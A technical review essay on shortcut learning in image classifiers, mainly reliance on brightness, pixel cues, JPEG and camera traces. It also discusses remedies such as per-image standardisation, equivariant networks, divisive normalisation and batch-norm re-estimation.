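Suppose a network has to tell gulls from owls, and photographers took most of the gull pictures by day and most of the owl pictures at dusk. The mean pixel value averages 130 for gulls and 110 for owls, with a standard deviation of 40 within each class (made-up numbers). If both classes follow a normal distribution and are equally common, a rule that answers "gull" for every picture above 120 is right 60% of the time. If brightness is unrelated to the other evidence within each class, the best classifier raises the log odds of "gull" by

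(130 − 110) / 40² = 0.0125

for every extra grey level. For a picture that the other evidence leaves at even odds, an offset of 10 raises the probability of "gull" to 53%, and an offset of 40 raises it to 62%.

Using brightness this way improves accuracy as long as new pictures come from the same source as the training data, but it misleads the network when someone photographs an owl at noon. A shortcut is a cue that works in the training data but is not part of what defines the class. The 2020 review *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* discusses shortcuts in computer vision, language processing and other fields.

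If all the training pictures had been equally bright, brightness could not have predicted the label, and its weight would have depended on chance and on the training procedure. The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| Experiment | Training left the property unconstrained | The property predicted the label |
|---|---|---|
| Give test pictures another class's typical value | Any errors need not favour that class | Errors shift towards that class |
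| Keep the link between property and label in the test pictures | No gain in accuracy | Higher accuracy |
| Strengthen the link in training, with the same overall range of values | Little effect | More dependence on the property |

A drop in accuracy after an offset is consistent with both columns, so we cannot use accuracy figures like those Hu and colleagues measured on brightened photographs to determine which column applies.

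In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), researchers edited simple statistics of one class of pictures to match those of another, and networks early in training classified the edited pictures as the other class. Later in training, the networks could no longer classify artificial pictures that matched real ones only in such simple statistics. According to *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025), which reviews related work, the decision boundary at first depends only on the mean of each class, and later also on more complex statistics. These means have a separate value for each pixel, so they include differences in overall brightness. A network probably picks up such differences early, but a fully trained one may rely on them much less.

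### One pixel that gives away the class

The clearest evidence that a network has learned to depend on a cue comes from experiments in which researchers add the cue themselves. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues did this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) with binary shiftMNIST, a version of the MNIST digits. Each training picture has one extra pixel at its left border, whose position reveals the digit. The test pictures do not have this pixel.

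A ResNet labelled all the training pictures correctly but only 26.2% of the test pictures. On ordinary MNIST, networks usually get more than 98% right, so the digits were not hard to recognize. The network had learned to rely on the pixel and learned little about the digits' shapes.

The extra pixel is one of 784. If it is white, it raises the picture's mean by about a third of a grey level, whatever the digit. The network therefore could have identified the digit only from the pixel's position, not from the mean or the histogram. Jacobsen and colleagues describe the pictures as almost unchanged, but they did not test whether people notice the pixel. Anyone looking for a white dot on a black background could probably find it, so it is safer to say that the change leaves the digit recognizable than that it is undetectable.

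In a second version, each digit in the training pictures had its own kind of background texture, plainly visible to people. The test pictures combined digits and textures at random, and the ResNet classified 12.2% of them correctly, barely above the 10% it would have scored by following the texture alone.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual measure of error in training, which gives a network no reason to use the shape of a digit once the pixel already predicts the label. To test this, they used a network that discards no information and divides its final output into class scores and a remainder. They trained a second classifier to read the digit from the remainder and trained the network to make that classifier fail, which forced information about the digit into the scores. On the one-pixel task, this raised the network's accuracy on images without the pixel cue from 42.9% to 65.3%,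 though the network still relied heavily on the pixel.

Removing a cue doesn't fully show that a network relied on it, because the network has never seen a picture without the cue and might fail for that reason alone. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) also tested pictures that carried the cue for the wrong class. They were looking for a way to stop others from training networks on someone's photographs without permission. For each of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, they chose one pixel position and one extreme colour, such as pure red or white, and set that pixel to that colour in every training picture of the class. They compared a ResNet-18 trained on these pictures with one trained on the originals. The table gives accuracies on the training pictures, in per cent.

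| Test pictures | Trained on original pictures | Trained on pictures with the pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 99.96 | 15.48 |
| With the pixel of their own class | 99.52 | 99.97 |
| With a pixel change taken from a random picture (correct answer: the class of the pixel) | 9.82 | 72.43 |

The network trained on the originals lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy when the pixel was present, so the pixel hides nothing important and is not disruptive in itself. The other network followed the pixel 72% of the time when the pixel came from another picture. The figure may be higher for an exact copy of the cue, because Wu and colleagues transferred the difference between the old and new colours rather than the new colour itself, so the transferred pixel often had a slightly different colour from the one in training.

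Five other networks of various designs, two of them small transformers, scored between 11% and 22% on ordinary test pictures after training with the pixel, compared with 70% to 96% after training without it. Wu and colleagues claim that people cannot tell the altered pictures from the originals, but this is also untested. Someone who enlarges a 32-by-32-pixel picture may well see a pure red pixel in it.

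### Brightness patterns as a cue

Brightness can serve as a cue in the same way. In *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021) gave each class its own pattern of lighter and darker patches and applied it to every training picture in that class. To make a pattern for CIFAR-10, they placed 32 squares at random positions, allowing overlaps. Each square multiplied the pixel values under it by 0.9 or 1.1, with equal probability.

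A ResNet-18 trained on ordinary pictures labelled more than 70% of unaltered test pictures correctly, while one trained on pictures with the patterns stayed below 40%. For another cue, Evtimov and colleagues set a scattering of pixels, different for each class, to the maximum value. On ImageNet, a network trained with this cue labelled up to 90% of the altered training pictures correctly but less than 30% of the unaltered test pictures.

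The patterns are mild but sometimes visible. Where a square with a factor of 0.9 borders one with a factor of 1.1, a grey of 128 becomes 115 on one side and 141 on the other, and the lighter side emits about 55% more light. People would see that step in a clear sky but might miss it in foliage. Objects stay recognisable in either case, although again nobody measured this.

When Evtimov and colleagues randomly cropped, rotated and brightened the training pictures, the patterns no longer prevented the network from learning. The researchers suggest a stronger, more visible version of the patterns, with a factor of 0.7.

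These patterns vary across the image, so a network can detect them by comparing neighbouring patches. The ratio between two patches stays the same when the whole picture gets darker, so even a network that ignored every uniform gain could learn this cue. Giving each class its own uniform offset would provide a weaker cue, because photographs already differ so much in overall brightness. As with the gulls and owls, the network would probably depend somewhat on brightness, but not nearly enough for it to replace the shape of the bird.

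### Traces of processing and cameras in 47 encoders

In all these experiments, researchers planted the cue. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for similar dependence in existing networks. They tested 47 encoders, of which 24 had learned to match pictures with captions (like CLIP), 11 had learned from class labels, and 12 from pictures alone (like DINOv2).

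The researchers asked whether the numbers that an encoder produces reveal how someone had processed or taken the picture. They kept each encoder fixed and trained a linear classifier on its output to predict one property at a time:

| Property | Possible answers | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 6 | 16.7% |
| Sharpening | 3 | 33.3% |
| Resizing | 3 | 33.3% |
| Interpolation method used in resizing | 4 | 25% |
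| Camera manufacturer | 9 | 11.1% |
| Camera model | 88 | 1.1% |
| Smartphone model | 12 | 8.3% |
| Smartphone or other camera | 2 | 50% |
| Exposure time | 16 | 6.3% |
| Aperture | 17 | 5.9% |
| ISO speed (sensitivity to light) | 16 | 6.3% |
| Focal length | 13 | 7.7% |

For the first four properties, they used randomly chosen settings to process pictures from ImageNet and iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. With some encoders trained on captions, the classifier identified the compression, sharpening or resizing of ImageNet pictures more than 80% of the time. The interpolation method was the hardest to identify, though accuracy with the best encoders was still well above 25%. Accuracy was generally lowest with encoders trained on pictures alone.

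The tests of camera properties needed more care, because a classifier might guess a long focal length just from seeing a bird. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with the camera settings stored in the files, and made sure that no photographer's pictures were in both the training and test sets. They also covered the centre of each picture so that almost none of its content remained. In the revised version of the study, they covered 95% of each picture after cropping it, which they consider equivalent to the 90% in the conference version.

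Even so, the classifiers did well above chance. When they predicted the camera's manufacturer, accuracy was above 20% with every caption-trained encoder and above 30% with some. It never exceeded 30% with encoders trained on pictures alone. Accuracy was higher when the pictures were left uncovered, which suggests that what people photograph is related to the camera and settings they use, as the second explanation requires.

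A classifier may be able to recover a property from an encoder's output even if that property does not affect the results of tasks that use the encoder. For example, an encoder could record an image's compression in numbers that do not affect which object a later program recognises.

### A plain mismatch and a mismatch tied to the label

To find out whether the traces matter for recognition, Ramos and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier. It compares the encoder's output for a test picture with the outputs for a set of labelled pictures, and takes the most common label among the ten closest (or the single closest for iNaturalist). The researchers varied how they had processed the labelled pictures in five ways:

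| Set-up | Labelled pictures of the correct class | All other labelled pictures |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | Same processing as the test picture | Same |
| All different | Different | Different |
| Correct class the same | Same | Different |
| Correct class different | Different | Same |
| Random | Random | Random |

In the second set-up, all the labelled pictures had the same processing, but the test picture had a different one. Most robustness tests examine this kind of mismatch, and here accuracy was usually only slightly lower than in the first set-up. Random processing gave similar results. Accuracy changed substantially only in the third and fourth set-ups, where the processing depended on whether a labelled picture belonged to the correct class.

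Some made-up distances show why. Suppose the closest picture of the correct class is 3 units away from the test picture, the closest picture of a wrong class is 4 units away, and a difference in processing adds 2 units. If both labelled pictures differ from the test picture in processing, the distances become 5 and 6, and the correct one is still closer. If only the picture of the correct class differs, the distances are 5 and 4, and the classifier picks the wrong label. If only the other picture differs, they are 3 and 6, and the correct one is closer by a wider margin. Adding 2 units assumes that a change in processing moves the encoder's output in a direction unrelated to the differences between classes. A change that moved the output towards another class could cause errors even when both labelled pictures differ from the test picture in processing.

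Compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while the interpolation method made hardly any difference. The caption-trained encoders were the most sensitive, and those trained on pictures alone were the least. Among the encoders trained on labels, those with the ConvNeXt design were notably sensitive. The effect can be small in an ordinary classifier. In later measurements on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, accuracy differed between the third and fourth set-ups by 2.7 percentage points for compression and 4.2 for resizing.

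The third and fourth set-ups are deliberately extreme. Each test picture needs its own version of the labelled set, which the researchers can prepare only because they already know the right answer. The results therefore do not show how often such errors occur in ordinary use. A milder form of the problem could easily arise, for example if a company photographed one product only with an old camera and another only with a phone.

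Ramos and colleagues describe the changes as subtle and often imperceptible, but they did not test whether people could see them. Their description is plausible for JPEG quality settings of 75 and 95 at normal viewing size. It is less plausible for the strongest sharpening, which multiplies every difference between a pixel and its blurred surroundings by four.

### The same scene from two cameras

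Ramos and colleagues also used 730 pairs of photographs to test the effect of the camera. Each pair shows the same object or scene from the same angle, with one photograph taken on a smartphone and the other on an older digital camera. The encoder receives one photograph of a pair, and the task is to find the other among many photographs of different scenes. Recall is the proportion of searches in which the right photograph comes first.

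All the encoders did worse when the photographs of other scenes came from the same type of camera as the query. One encoder found nearly every match when those photographs came from the other type. When they came from the same type, it ranked a photograph of a different scene above one of the same scene in more than 15% of its searches, apparently because the camera type matched. The caption-trained encoders again showed the largest differences.

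A phone and an old compact camera differ in colour, noise, sharpening and automatic exposure, and a person who saw the two photographs side by side would probably notice some of these differences. The camera change is therefore detectable, though people may still recognise what is in the photographs. The test cannot show which of the differences misled the encoders.

### What causes the dependence

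Encoders trained on pictures alone usually learn from heavily altered copies of each picture, while caption-trained ones often do not. Ramos and colleagues suspected that this explains the difference between them. They trained a CLIP-style encoder on captioned photographs with and without random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blurring. They also repeated the comparison starting from an already trained encoder. In both cases, the alterations made it much harder for a classifier to recover the processing and greatly reduced the effect of processing on recognition. The camera properties also became harder to recover, but less consistently.

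This result fits both explanations. Random blurring exposes the network to variation it would not otherwise have learned to ignore, and it also erases fine traces that might have predicted the caption. SigLIP, another caption-trained encoder, is an exception because it reveals relatively little about compression even though its training did not include heavy alterations. Ramos and colleagues conclude that they cannot definitively identify the source of the problem.

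A year later, five of the six researchers argued in *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) that the dependence arises because processing and camera settings correlate with the labels or captions in the training data. They measured the link between JPEG settings and classes with Cramér's V, which is 0 if two properties are unrelated and 1 if one determines the other. The value was 0.047 for the usual ImageNet and 0.067 for the larger ImageNet-21K. Networks trained on the larger collection were consistently more sensitive to processing, but the collections also differ in size and in their classes, so this comparison alone is weak evidence.

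Their main experiment directly varies the link between JPEG settings and image classes. They assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Each training picture received either its class's setting or a random one, and the probability of receiving the class's setting ranged from 0 to 100% across versions of the dataset. About 45 classes share each setting, so the setting alone cannot identify a class, but it can rule out most of the others.

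As the link between class and compression became stronger, a ResNet-50 revealed more about a picture's compression, and compression interfered more with recognition. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures hardly changed for weak links and fell considerably for strong ones, but it rose on test pictures with the same link. The second explanation predicts these results. The range of compression settings was the same in every version, and even at 80%, a fifth of each class's pictures had random settings. Two transformers gave similar results, as did a ResNet-50 whose training pictures varied in size instead of compression.

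A stronger planted link with compression also made it easier to recover the amount of resizing, the camera manufacturer and the aperture. The network had apparently become more sensitive to fine traces in general.

Stojnić and colleagues also tested how well a classifier could recover the compression from different layers of the network. In an ordinary ResNet-50, accuracy rose over the first three blocks of layers and fell in the later ones. In a network trained with a strong link, it kept rising to the end. Early layers therefore pick up the trace in both networks, but later layers discard it only in the ordinary one.

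Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with the second explanation. They trained networks on pictures from an image generator, all saved with the same JPEG settings, so those settings could not predict the label. A classifier still identified the compression of test pictures 29.9% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing and 37.3% for a network trained on real photographs. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the generator had reproduced the traces in its own training pictures. But the first explanation is simpler, because compression never varied in training and so the network was never trained to ignore it. Both causes probably contribute. The experiments show that a link with the label can increase the dependence, but not that every network's dependence began with such a link.

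### How far this applies to brightness

Most of these properties say little about a uniform change in brightness, because sharpening and compression, like resizing, mainly affect fine detail.

Exposure time is more closely related to a picture's brightness, but it does not measure it. In the Flickr photographs, exposure times range from 1/1,000 to 1/30 of a second. If nothing else changed, the longest exposure would collect about 33 times as much light as the shortest, but an automatic camera sets a long exposure when the scene is dark. The two pictures can therefore have the same mean pixel value and differ in motion blur instead.

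Ramos and colleagues also used ImageNet-ES, for which other researchers had rephotographed ImageNet pictures under deliberately varied camera settings and lighting. There, brightness probably did vary with the exposure, and the exposure time could be predicted from the output of encoders of all three kinds with accuracy well above the 25% expected by chance. Ramos and colleagues note that the wide range of settings may make the differences easier to detect. The test does not show whether those differences changed which objects the encoders recognised.

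Exposure correlates with content in at least one large training collection. Among about 40 million captioned web pictures with camera data, Stojnić and colleagues found that photographs of birds and kitchens differed clearly in exposure time. They selected three sets of 6.4 million pictures in which the link between topic and camera settings was weaker than usual, typical or stronger. Networks trained on the set with the strongest link were the least accurate, and camera type interfered most with their recognition. But the settings included the manufacturer, aperture and ISO speed as well as exposure time, so the result cannot be attributed to brightness.

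A direct test would repeat the JPEG experiment with brightness offsets, giving each class its own typical brightness and varying how many of the class's training pictures have that brightness. If the second explanation holds for brightness, brightening a test picture should make the network more likely to assign it to a class that was bright in training.

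## Ways to make a network ignore brightness and contrast

Changes in contrast lower accuracy much more than changes in brightness do, so there is more accuracy to recover. Schneider and colleagues list AlexNet's error rates on ImageNet-C, where both changes are visible, as 56.5% for brightened pictures and 85.3% for low-contrast ones. ResNet-50's corruption errors of 57 and 71 are percentages of AlexNet's error rates, so ResNet-50 mislabelled about 32% of the brightened pictures and 61% of the low-contrast ones, against 23.9% of the unchanged ones.

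A network's weights and biases may only suit the brightness and contrast of its training pictures. If this causes the extra errors, cancelling the offset and the gain should remove most of those errors. It should help much less if the altered pictures have lost information or if the network fails for some other reason. The remedies cancel different things, so their results also test the explanation.

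### Standardising each picture by its own statistics

The simplest remedy replaces the fixed constants of ordinary standardisation with the picture's own mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x):

T(x) = (x − μ(x)) / σ(x)

Suppose every pixel value x becomes ax + c, with a positive. The mean becomes aμ(x) + c and the standard deviation becomes aσ(x), so

T(ax + c) = (ax + c − aμ(x) − c) / (aσ(x)) = (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) = T(x)

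The network receives the same numbers as before, so it returns the same label, whatever its weight sums and biases are. (A negative gain would produce a photographic negative and reverse the sign of T.) The proof does not show whether the label is correct.

The proof covers only offsets and gains. The table shows the results of applying several changes to the four-pixel image with values 56, 231, 24 and 2, each followed by this standardisation.

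| Change | Numbers that reach the network |
|---|---|
| None | −0.25, 1.69, −0.60, −0.84 |
| Offset of 10 | −0.25, 1.69, −0.60, −0.84 |
| Gain of 0.5 (before rounding) | −0.25, 1.69, −0.60, −0.84 |
| Offset of 120, with clipping | 0.03, 1.60, −0.60, −1.04 |
| Gamma of 0.5 | 0.04, 1.57, −0.47, −1.15 |
| Gain of 0.5 on the first two pixels only | −0.33, 1.69, −0.42, −0.93 |

The last row imitates a shadow across half the picture. No single offset and gain can describe a shadow, so subtracting one mean and dividing by one standard deviation can't remove it. Madan and colleagues standardised each picture in this way and still often found misleading lighting.

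Standardisation also amplifies noise in flat pictures. A typical photograph has a standard deviation of about 58 grey levels, so noise of one level becomes about 0.017 after the division. If a photograph of a plain wall varies only because of that noise, the noise becomes 1, as strong as all the variation in an ordinary photograph. Reducing a typical photograph's contrast to 5%, the harshest setting in ImageNet-C, lowers its standard deviation from 58 to 2.9. Dividing by 2.9 restores the edges but makes rounding errors 20 times as strong as in the original. That matters because the networks Geirhos and colleagues tested performed far worse with noise than with low contrast.

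Adding a constant k to the standard deviation limits the amplification but makes the invariance only approximate. If every pixel value is multiplied by a, the network receives a(x − μ) / (aσ + k), which still depends on a.

Developers also have to choose which pixel values to average. Saied and Fleuret pool all three colour channels because they want to remove a change that affects every channel equally. Computing separate statistics for each channel removes this change and others, including many colour casts. ImageNet-C's contrast test moves each channel towards that channel's own mean. Separate statistics undo this exactly, apart from rounding and compression, but pooled statistics don't. If the channel means are 90, 110 and 150 and each channel has a standard deviation of 50, keeping 5% of the contrast and then standardising with pooled statistics restores the detail to only about a ninth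 of its usual strength. This is because the differences between the channel means remain after the contrast is reduced and account for most of the pooled standard deviation.

A less obvious drawback is that an object's values now depend on its background. Fur with a pixel value of 100 becomes −2 in a snowy scene with a mean of 180 and a standard deviation of 40. In a darker scene with a mean of 80 and the same standard deviation, it becomes 0.5. The method removes the effect of uniform lighting changes but introduces a new kind of variation that the network has to learn to handle.

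### Networks that carry an offset through every layer

Cotogni and Cusano leave the offset in the picture and build a network whose output changes by exactly the same amount. With **1** for a list of ones and Δ for the offset, every layer has to satisfy

f(x + Δ**1**) = f(x) + Δ**1**

For a weighted sum, this requires the weights to add up to 1, as mentioned earlier. Ordinary training does not keep them at that total, so the software corrects them after each training step. If n weights add up to S, it can subtract (S − 1)/n from each one. In a colour network, Cotogni and Cusano assign every feature to a red, green or blue group. For each feature, the weights on its own group add up to 1 and the weights on each of the other groups add up to 0, so an offset in one colour shifts only the features in that colour's group.

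An ordinary ReLU would break the rule because its threshold is fixed at zero. The modified version instead raises any value below the group's mean to that mean, so 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 become 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. If an offset of 0.1 is added, the threshold also rises by 0.1, and the inputs 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 become 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9. ResNets also add a block's input to its output, which would count the offset twice, so the modified block subtracts the group mean once.

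Before the first layer, the software converts the stored values to amounts of light and takes the negative logarithm, which turns a lamp's factor I into an offset:

−log(Ix) = −log x − log I

With natural logarithms, doubling a lamp's brightness lowers every value by 0.69, in both shadows and highlights. At the end, the network averages three scores for each class, one per colour group, and softmax then cancels the offsets.

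To test the design, they multiplied the light in test pictures by the colour of an imaginary lamp with a random hue. A lamp with a saturation of 0 is white and leaves the picture unchanged. At a saturation of 0.9, at least one channel keeps only a tenth of its light. The tint is plainly visible, and nobody measured how well people recognised the objects under it. The table gives percentage error rates for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

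| Method | CIFAR-10, saturation 0 | CIFAR-10, 0.9 | ImageNet, 0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 8.67 | 29.0 | 24.59 | 26.09 | 31.17 |
| Automatic colour balancing first | 9.19 | 11.0 | 24.95 | 25.32 | 26.53 |
| Training with random colour changes | 9.20 | 11.9 | 28.09 | 29.21 | 33.91 |
| Offset-equivariant network | 8.88 | 9.29 | 24.85 | 24.92 | 25.71 |

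The equivariant network's nearly constant error is unsurprising, because the test applied exactly the change that the design cancels. Real changes in lighting can be different, since scenes often have several lamps and highlights already at 255 cannot get brighter. The result for unchanged pictures is more informative. The ImageNet network could not use the strength or colour of the light as a cue, yet it made only 0.26 percentage points more errors than the ordinary one. So absolute brightness and colour cast add little to the accuracy that a ResNet-50 can reach on ImageNet. This favours the view that ordinary networks depend on brightness mostly because training does not prevent it, rather than because it helps them much. A weak link between brightness and class could still affect an ordinary network, though.

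Very dark pixels limit the method. Since the logarithm of zero is infinite, Cotogni and Cusano raise every amount of light below 0.0002 of the maximum to that level. After a channel loses nine tenths of its light, stored values from 0 to 6 all end up at this minimum, which probably explains part of the rise in error at a saturation of 0.9. At a saturation of 1, at least one channel is completely dark, and the error on CIFAR-10 jumps to 28.17%. The logarithm also magnifies noise in the shadows, because it changes about 60 times as much when the stored value goes from 1 to 2 as when it goes from 200 to 201.

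### A wrapper for any network

Adding gain to the requirement gives normalisation equivariance, f(ax + c) = af(x) + c for every positive a. Older methods enforced it by restricting every layer, which ruled out standard parts of transformers. Saied and Fleuret put an unrestricted network g inside a wrapper instead:

f(x) = σ(x) g(T(x)) + μ(x)**1**

A uniform change doesn't affect T(x), so g returns the same output. The wrapper then multiplies that output by aσ(x) and adds aμ(x) + c, which gives af(x) + c. For a completely flat picture, T would divide by zero, so the definition sets T(x) to a list of zeros. The software adds 0.00001 to the standard deviation to keep the division stable. This is too small to prevent T from amplifying noise, since one grey level is about 0.004 on the scale from 0 to 1.

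The evidence for the wrapper comes from denoising, not classification. Saied and Fleuret trained networks to remove noise of one strength and tested them on other strengths. SwinIR, a transformer trained on noise with a standard deviation of 10 grey levels, did badly at 90 levels, where anyone can see the noise, but remained stable with the wrapper. When the test noise matched the training noise, the wrapper made little difference. On a standard set of 12 pictures, it changed the usual quality score of DnCNN, a convolutional network, from 34.92 to 34.77 decibels at a noise level of 10 and from 27.17 to 27.22 at a level of 50 (higher is better). The wrapper added no measurable time on a graphics processor, while building the property into every layer made a network take up to 1.7 times as long.

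Halving the pixel values of a picture with a noise level of 20 produces a fainter picture with a noise level of 10, so a denoiser that treats the two alike can apply what it learned at one noise level to another. A classifier does not have this advantage, so the measured improvements do not carry over to it. The proof of invariance does carry over, because a classifier does not need the final restoring step, and without that step the wrapper is just per-image standardisation.

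### Local adaptation copied from the eye

Retinal cells adapt to the light in their own part of the scene, which should help with shadows. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, placed a fixed model of this early processing in front of ordinary classifiers. Its first step is light adaptation:

x_LA = (x − m) / m

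where m is a weighted average of the pixel values around x. A pixel of 60 in surroundings of 50 gives 0.2, and doubling both values still gives 0.2. The formula therefore cancels a gain, but not an offset. Adding 50 to both values gives 110 and 100, and the result drops to 0.1.

Next come filters that compare a small centre with its surroundings, in four parallel channels. One of these channels, modelled on the cells of the magnocellular pathway, then divides each output d by the local contrast s:

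d / (0.3 + s)

Here s is the square root of a local average of d². If d and s are both 0.6, the result is 0.67. If contrast falls by 90%, both become 0.06 and the result is 0.17, so a tenfold drop in contrast reduces the result only fourfold. At very low contrast, the constant 0.3 dominates the sum, and the division corrects almost none of the loss. The constant also keeps the division from amplifying noise in flat areas without limit.

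Piper and colleagues trained networks on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel pictures, and tested them on a version with the same 15 visible corruptions as ImageNet-C. They also tested a larger front end that adds filters modelled on the cortex's first visual area. Accuracies are percentages averaged over four training runs.

| Network | Unchanged pictures | Average of 15 corruptions | Brightness | Contrast |
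|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 58.00 | 22.0 | 9.30 | 24.07 |
| With the retinal front end | 57.60 | 24.7 | 11.50 | 26.89 |
| With retinal and cortical front ends | 55.70 | 26.0 | 10.87 | 29.54 |

The retinal front end improved average accuracy on corrupted pictures by about 12% in relative terms, but only 2.7 percentage points. It lowered accuracy on unchanged pictures by 0.4 points, or by 1.4 points with VGG16 as the main network.

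Accuracy is much lower for brightness than for contrast, the reverse of what the ImageNet-C results would suggest, so the headings of those two columns may be the wrong way round. Either way, the retinal front end gained only two to three points on each, far short of full invariance. The formulas help to explain why, since the brightness test adds to the pixel values, a change that light adaptation does not cancel, and only one of the four channels corrects for contrast. Accuracy also rose by 3.5 points on pictures with one common kind of noise, which adaptation to brightness would not explain. Piper and colleagues did not test the steps separately, so some of the gain may come from the filters.

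These pictures were also too small to test local adaptation properly. The filter that computes m is 85 pixels wide, which is wider than the pictures, so m is an average over much of each picture. A narrower filter would follow shadows better but erase more of each object's own shade. Inside any evenly coloured area larger than the filter, x equals m and the output is zero, whether the area is part of a black cat or a white one.

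Divisive normalisation applies the division inside the network and lets training set its strength. Hernández-Cámara, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2024), in *Why Divisive Normalization works in image segmentation?*, used the formula

y = z / (β + Σ γ|z′|)

where z is a filter's output, the sum runs over the outputs z′ at neighbouring positions and in all channels, and β and the weights γ are learned. If z is 5, β is 1 and the sum is 9, then y is 0.50. Halving all the filter outputs lowers y only to 0.45. In a faint part of the picture, where z is 0.5 and the sum 0.9, the same halving lowers y by about a third. An offset passes through unless the filters before the division already cancel it.

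They added four such layers to a network for segmentation, which assigns each pixel to a class such as "road" or "car", and trained it on clear daytime photographs of German streets. Then they changed the luminance or contrast of test photographs and compared the network's output with its output for the originals. They measured the match by intersection over union, which is the area where the two outputs agree divided by the area that either one covers. A value of 1 means the outputs are the same.

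| Visible change | Without divisive normalisation | With divisive normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Luminance × 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Luminance × 1.4 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Contrast × 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Contrast × 1.4 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Dense artificial fog | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The largest improvement was for reduced contrast, the change that division should counteract best. The output also matched the correct segmentation more closely, with the score rising from 0.75 to 0.77 on ordinary daytime photographs and from 0.24 to 0.29 on night ones. Even with the new layers, the network was practically unusable in the dark. The tests did not include a classifier, so it is unknown how much the layers would help with image labels.

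### Re-estimating the statistics of batch normalisation

In normal use, batch normalisation applies a fixed multiplication and addition, which preserves an offset. Schneider and colleagues update its stored mean μ_s and variance σ_s² with the mean μ_t and variance σ_t² of n new pictures:

μ = (N μ_s + n μ_t) / (N + n)

σ² = (N σ_s² + n σ_t²) / (N + n)

N is the number of pictures that the stored values count as. If an offset raises a channel's output by cS in all n pictures, the new mean removes the fraction n / (N + n) of that rise. When N is 16, it removes a third of the rise with eight pictures and 97% with 512. The method needs no labels and does not change the weights.

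The table gives the average corruption error of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better. The score without the update is 76.7.

| New pictures (n) | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 | 75.4 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| 32 | 64.5 | 63.4 | 63.2 |
| 512 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 61.9 |

One picture gives a poor estimate of how a channel behaves. If that estimate gets as much weight as the values stored from training, the network does worse than AlexNet. One picture still helps if the stored values keep most of the weight, and using more than about 32 pictures adds little. With all 50,000 pictures of each corruption and severity, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%, and it made fewer errors on all 15 corruptions, including brightness and contrast.

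The weights stayed the same, so the network must already have had filters that could recognise many of the objects it had been mislabelling. An experiment by Benz and colleagues suggests that the mismatch lowers accuracy most in the early layers, where an offset or gain first enters. Updating all layers of a ResNet-18 raised its average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures from 73.9% to 84.3%. Updating only the first third gave 83.1%, and updating only the last third gave 73.5%.

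Their results for brightness and contrast, however, are disappointing. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a small ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at the middle severity. The update used 32 pictures and none of the stored values.

| | Brightness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Stored statistics | 90.44 | 80.56 |
| Re-estimated statistics | 82.64 | 80.62 |
| Network trained on the same change | 91.59 | 91.57 |

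Brightening had hardly reduced accuracy, so the update had little to correct. It lowered accuracy instead, probably because 32 small photographs gave a poor estimate of the statistics. If the poor estimate did about as much harm in the contrast test, the correction itself may have raised accuracy there by several points, cancelling the loss. ResNet-20 also gained less from the update than larger networks did. Averaged over all the corruptions, its accuracy rose by 5 points, while a ResNet-56's rose by 11.

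Like the adjusted biases described earlier, the update works only if the pictures share the same shift. When Schneider and colleagues mixed all the corruptions and severities together, the update lowered ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. The pictures also need a normal mixture of classes. If a phone updated its statistics on photos that were mostly of dogs, for example, it would partly remove the features that dogs share. Schneider and colleagues therefore recommend shuffling the test set.

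Replacing the stored values completely can lower accuracy sharply when the new pictures differ in more than brightness. You and colleagues tried this on VLCS, a collection of photographs from four sources, with networks trained on three sources and tested on the fourth. Accuracy fell from 77.2% to 57.9%. They argue that the learned weights fit the old statistics, so new statistics can make classes harder to tell apart. They therefore recommend giving the stored values 90% of the weight in classification, which corresponds to an N of nine times n.

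The update helps networks less when their training was more varied. Schneider and colleagues found that it lowered the average corruption error of a ResNeXt-101 network with ordinary ImageNet training from 66.6 to 56.7. For a network of the same design first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, the update lowered the error only from 51.7 to 51.6. It slightly raised the error of a larger version.

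A network without batch normalisation has no stored statistics to update. This includes transformers that use only layer normalisation, and the networks with group normalisation or the Fixup method that Schneider and colleagues trained. A shift can still harm such networks, but it affects the inputs to all their weights, so no simple correction in one place could remove it. Their developers can standardise each picture before it enters the network or change the training pictures. On the mixed corruptions, though, the Fixup network's error was 56.8%, lower than ResNet-50's with or without the update.

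### Training on pictures with altered brightness

Augmentation can also use random changes in brightness or contrast. For a single weighted sum, the effect of random offsets follows from a short calculation. Suppose the output should be t, training minimises the squared error, and each picture gets a random offset c with a mean of zero. The average squared error is then

(w · x + b − t)² + S² · E[c²]

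where S is the weight sum and E[c²] is the average squared offset. The first term is the ordinary error. The second is a penalty on the weight sum, so random offsets push it towards zero, which ordinary training does not do reliably. In a deep network, the pressure acts on the combined effect of all the layers, and individual filters can keep large weight sums.

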